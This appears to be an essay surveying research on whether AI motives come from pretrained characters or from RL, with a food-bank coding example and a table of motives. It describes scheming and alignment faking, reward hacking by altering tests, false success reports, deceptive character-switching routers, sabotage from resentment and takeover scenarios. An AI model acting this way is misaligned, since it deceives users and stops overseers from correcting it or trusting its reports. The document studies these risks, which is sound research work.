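RL can build goal-directed behavior from scratch, as it did in the networks that mastered chess and Go without any human games. But those networks had no characters to reuse. RL would do the same in a network that already knows how to play thousands of characters only if those characters weren't good enough for some reason.

Hubinger thinks training on long tasks could give AIs long-term goals. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train AIs for jobs such as running a business, where success depends on acquiring resources and influence over a long time. He argues that these jobs require an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals, so enough RL on them would create one. Most such agents would want to keep their goals and would therefore pretend to share the developers' aims. Their training scores would then no longer depend on their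 real goals, which could drift in any direction.

In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe at 20% to 25% from training on long tasks, 10% to 15% from RL that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 5% to 10% from pretraining that produces a misaligned model by itself. By late 2025, he had lowered the pretraining figure to 1% to 5% because larger pretrained models still acted as predictors rather than agents. Long tasks still worried him most, but he thought AI developers had barely encountered the problem, since models got little training on long-term goals in the real world.

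The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model that does a long job well has become a new kind of agent. Human executives also pursue long-term goals, and a model could do the job by playing one. Marks and colleagues mention a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to maximize profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Either an agent built by RL or a model playing an unscrupulous manager might behave this way.

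In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things in only two ways, by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about what it wants. He thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond human knowledge. In the discussion below the essay, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find new sciences and technologies. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or errors would build up. Byrnes argues that they would have to select ideas based on what achieves results, and that over the centuries this selection would replace the influence of pretraining. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

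One reader objected that humans also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitates people well might bring those instincts to its own discoveries. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a subject, but not the learning in between, at least for subjects missing from its training data. This supports his claim that imitation has limits. But his conclusion about ruthlessness also requires that selection by results change the models' motives as well as their ideas, and a scientist can give up a failed theory without becoming a worse person.

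Byrnes mainly expects this danger from a future kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all. For language models, he suggests that RL has an "exchange rate" at which they gain competence and lose lasting niceness. Human writing contains far more lasting niceness than niceness that ends once betrayal is advantageous. RL from human feedback doesn't distinguish between the two, so it leaves their ratio unchanged, but RL that rewards success by any means favors the second kind. Better tasks could improve the exchange rate, though he doesn't know whether they could prevent the loss entirely. He illustrates the tradeoff with a schematic diagram, supported partly by users' reports that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more.

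Marks and colleagues use the term "router" for a mechanism that chooses which character the model plays. A router would be an intermediate case between a model playing a character and a model having agency of its own. Suppose post-training rewards a model for keeping users engaged. A simple router could switch characters whenever the user seemed to lose interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it.

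A router could deceive people without any character telling a lie. In another of their examples, developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could usually play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. Bob's knowledge ends in 2020, so he would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be much simpler than the characters it chooses from. Its goal would probably be easy to guess from the training and might not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

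### Why scores can't reveal the motive

Redwood Research's behavioral selection model is a way to predict, from the rewards, which patterns of thought training would keep. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds. Fitness-seekers want high reward, or want training to select them, for its own sake. Schemers have some other long-term goal and seek high scores to have influence after training. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happen to score well together, such as flattering the user and writing the expected answers directly into a program.

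The highest-scoring versions of all three behave the same way in training, including cheating whenever that raises their scores, so scores give none of them an advantage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that simplicity might. A single goal that applies everywhere could be reinforced in more situations than a narrow habit. A schemer also needs extra reasoning to stop seeking high scores when they no longer serve its long-term goal. The model never uses that reasoning in training, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker.

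Kokotajlo describes a small experiment in which researchers trained a network to find cheese in mazes, always with the cheese near the top right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network moved past it toward the corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had worked equally well in training, so which goal the network learned depended on its own biases. If pretraining stays dominant in a language model, then when different motives earn the same reward, the model would tend to learn those that are common or vivid in text.

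### An agent that altered failing tests

Suppose RL has taught a coding agent to alter failing tests when it can't fix the code. The altered tests pass and the scoring software doesn't detect the change, so the agent gets full marks. After its release, a food bank asks it to fix a delivery program that sometimes loses orders. The program has no tests, and nobody will score the work. The agent can look for the cause, which is hard, or hide the error message and report success.

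If the agent's goals come from a character, its behavior depends on what sort of programmer would alter tests. A dishonest programmer would probably hide the error here too, and would also cut corners on work unrelated to code, such as summarizing a report without reading it. But if the training prompts had said that altering tests was fine, the same actions would fit a programmer who follows instructions, and that programmer would look for the cause of the error.

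If RL has distorted an honest character, the agent still thinks of itself as honest, but it now considers an error fixed when nothing visibly fails. It hides the error and sincerely reports that it fixed it. If asked directly whether it found the cause, the agent might answer truthfully, because a lie would be too obvious for it to explain away. It would probably be more trustworthy on work that RL hadn't covered.

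If RL has built a new agent, its behavior depends on the motive it acquired. A reward-seeking agent would see no reward to gain here, and Redwood Research finds "genuine ambiguity" about what it would do. It might act as though it were still in training, just in case, and do whatever a grader would accept. A schemer would probably fix the program properly, because a good reputation would bring it more trust and access. An agent with only a rote habit of altering tests could not act on that habit, because there are no tests here. Redwood Research suspects that such habits are less dangerous, because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances.

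With a router, the agent might also play a careful engineer until it got stuck and then switch to a careless one, because that switch had led to reward in training.

| Motive | Likely behavior at the food bank | What could help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest character from text | Hides the error | It also cuts corners on unrelated work |
| Honest character bent by RL | Hides the error and believes it is fixed | It admits the truth when asked directly |
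| Desire for reward | Does what a grader would probably accept | Its behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader |
| Hidden long-term goal | Finds the cause | It misbehaves when it has a real chance to gain power |
| Habit of altering tests | Tries to find the cause | The cheating returns when the program has tests |

At least three of these motives could lead a model to hide the error. Either a fairly harmless habit or a hidden long-term goal, the most dangerous motive in the table, could lead it to find the cause. We therefore can't tell from one test with no scorer which account is right.

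*From Personas to Intentions* argues that researchers need to look inside models and design interventions under which competing motives would produce different behavior, because different motives can produce identical behavior on familiar tasks. The experiment that gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about the grader was one such intervention. The late checkpoint's strong response fits a desire for reward, but it also fits a character like a student who wants to please the examiner. Distinguishing the two would require testing the model in situations where no examiner, real or imagined, could matter.

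### Takeover with human-like motives

In Cotra's main argument, AIs take over to secure reward. If models instead keep getting their motives from characters in text, takeover depends much more on which character training selects. Most people in human writing never try to seize power, and developers select for helpful characters, so many models might never develop that goal. But text also contains plenty of characters who try to seize power.

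Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. Resentment could arise because the Assistant has many human traits, so the model may portray it as someone who deserves moral consideration. If the model also portrays the Assistant as doing menial work it never agreed to, resentment would fit the character, and sabotage might too. This could happen whether or not the AI has real experiences. Training the Assistant to deny that it deserves moral consideration could backfire, because the model might infer that the Assistant is lying under pressure.

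A model could also pick up goals from stories about rebellious machines. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued by naming its goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded this goal. The opening words strongly suggested a villain, so the answer is poor evidence that Claude had a secret goal. Marks and colleagues also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips, which is harder to dismiss.

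A model playing a harmless assistant could still become dangerous by following the plot of a story. Because it has learned how stories go, it might have the assistant slowly become corrupt, like the chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord in *Breaking Bad*, without the assistant having planned it.

Hubinger argues that more capable models will tend to adopt more dangerous characters. A base model can imitate an AI from fiction, or it can act out its best guess of how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model does the latter badly, so RL favors the fictional AI unless the model is capable enough to score higher by acting as the superintelligence. Fictional villains are often easy to spot, but if the model's guess describes a misaligned superintelligence that hides its intentions, the resulting persona could be much harder to detect than today's personas. Its goals would still come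 from a character the model inferred in pretraining, even though no book describes that character exactly.

Byrnes would probably object that an AI limited to imitation could never become superintelligent. But takeover may not require superintelligence, because huge numbers of human-level copies that share a grudge could also be dangerous. These copies might not conspire reliably, though, because a takeover would need a motive that lasted for months across many of them. Personas drift in some long conversations, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* observes that current AIs tend to become unstable in very long contexts. Once AIs are stable enough to work together for that long, the same essay predicts that they will change their motives through reflection and contact with each other, so they might not act from the character chosen in training.

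Changing the pretraining data would be an important remedy if these were the main dangers, and results from Tice and colleagues suggest that it can help. Marks and colleagues want to add stories about AIs with traits that fiction rarely shows, such as being comfortable with shutdown or able to cooperate with many copies of themselves. They see Anthropic's constitution for Claude partly as a description of a new kind of character, which post-training then draws out.

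An experiment Hubinger describes suggests how developers could extend this. Researchers trained a model on documents about an AI that panders to the model scoring it, including a list of its habits. They then rewarded some of these habits, and the model developed the others too. Developers might do the same with good traits, rewarding the ones they can check and relying on the model to develop the rest from the described character. Problems should also be easier to detect if the model's motives are human-like, because researchers can use the many examples of deceit in human writing to find how a model represents deceit.

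Better pretraining text gives the model a better start if RL modifies characters learned in pretraining, but developers also have to fix the rewards. If RL instead builds a new agent, that agent may learn a great deal about people from the text without coming to care about them.

### How much RL a takeover goal requires

RL doesn't have to dominate training for an AI to develop takeover goals. Very little feedback can be enough to select a goal, and a base model may already be able to portray a character that wants power. That character only has to score better on some of the training tasks than the other characters the model could portray. Fine-tuning on insecure code and training on documents about reward hacking each made some models more misaligned with no further RL. Giving alarming answers in tests, as these models did, is far less serious than planning a takeover, but the results show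 that training can produce a misaligned character without a huge RL run.

RL dominance isn't sufficient either. A company could spend 95% of its training compute on short maths problems with exact answers, where money and influence wouldn't help. Long tasks are riskier, but their rewards can still favor good conduct, as Xiaomi's did in coding. A company could also penalize agents for taking access they didn't need, and a very large RL run that did this reliably might make a decent character more stable.

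An AI that behaves well in training could still be a schemer that does so only to get through it. But if graders reliably catch cheating, an honest agent can score as high as a schemer, and the rewards no longer favor either one. Whether training produces an honest agent or a schemer then depends on the model's biases, including whatever remains of the pretraining prior. Pretraining could therefore determine an AI's goals even if RL used nearly all of the compute.
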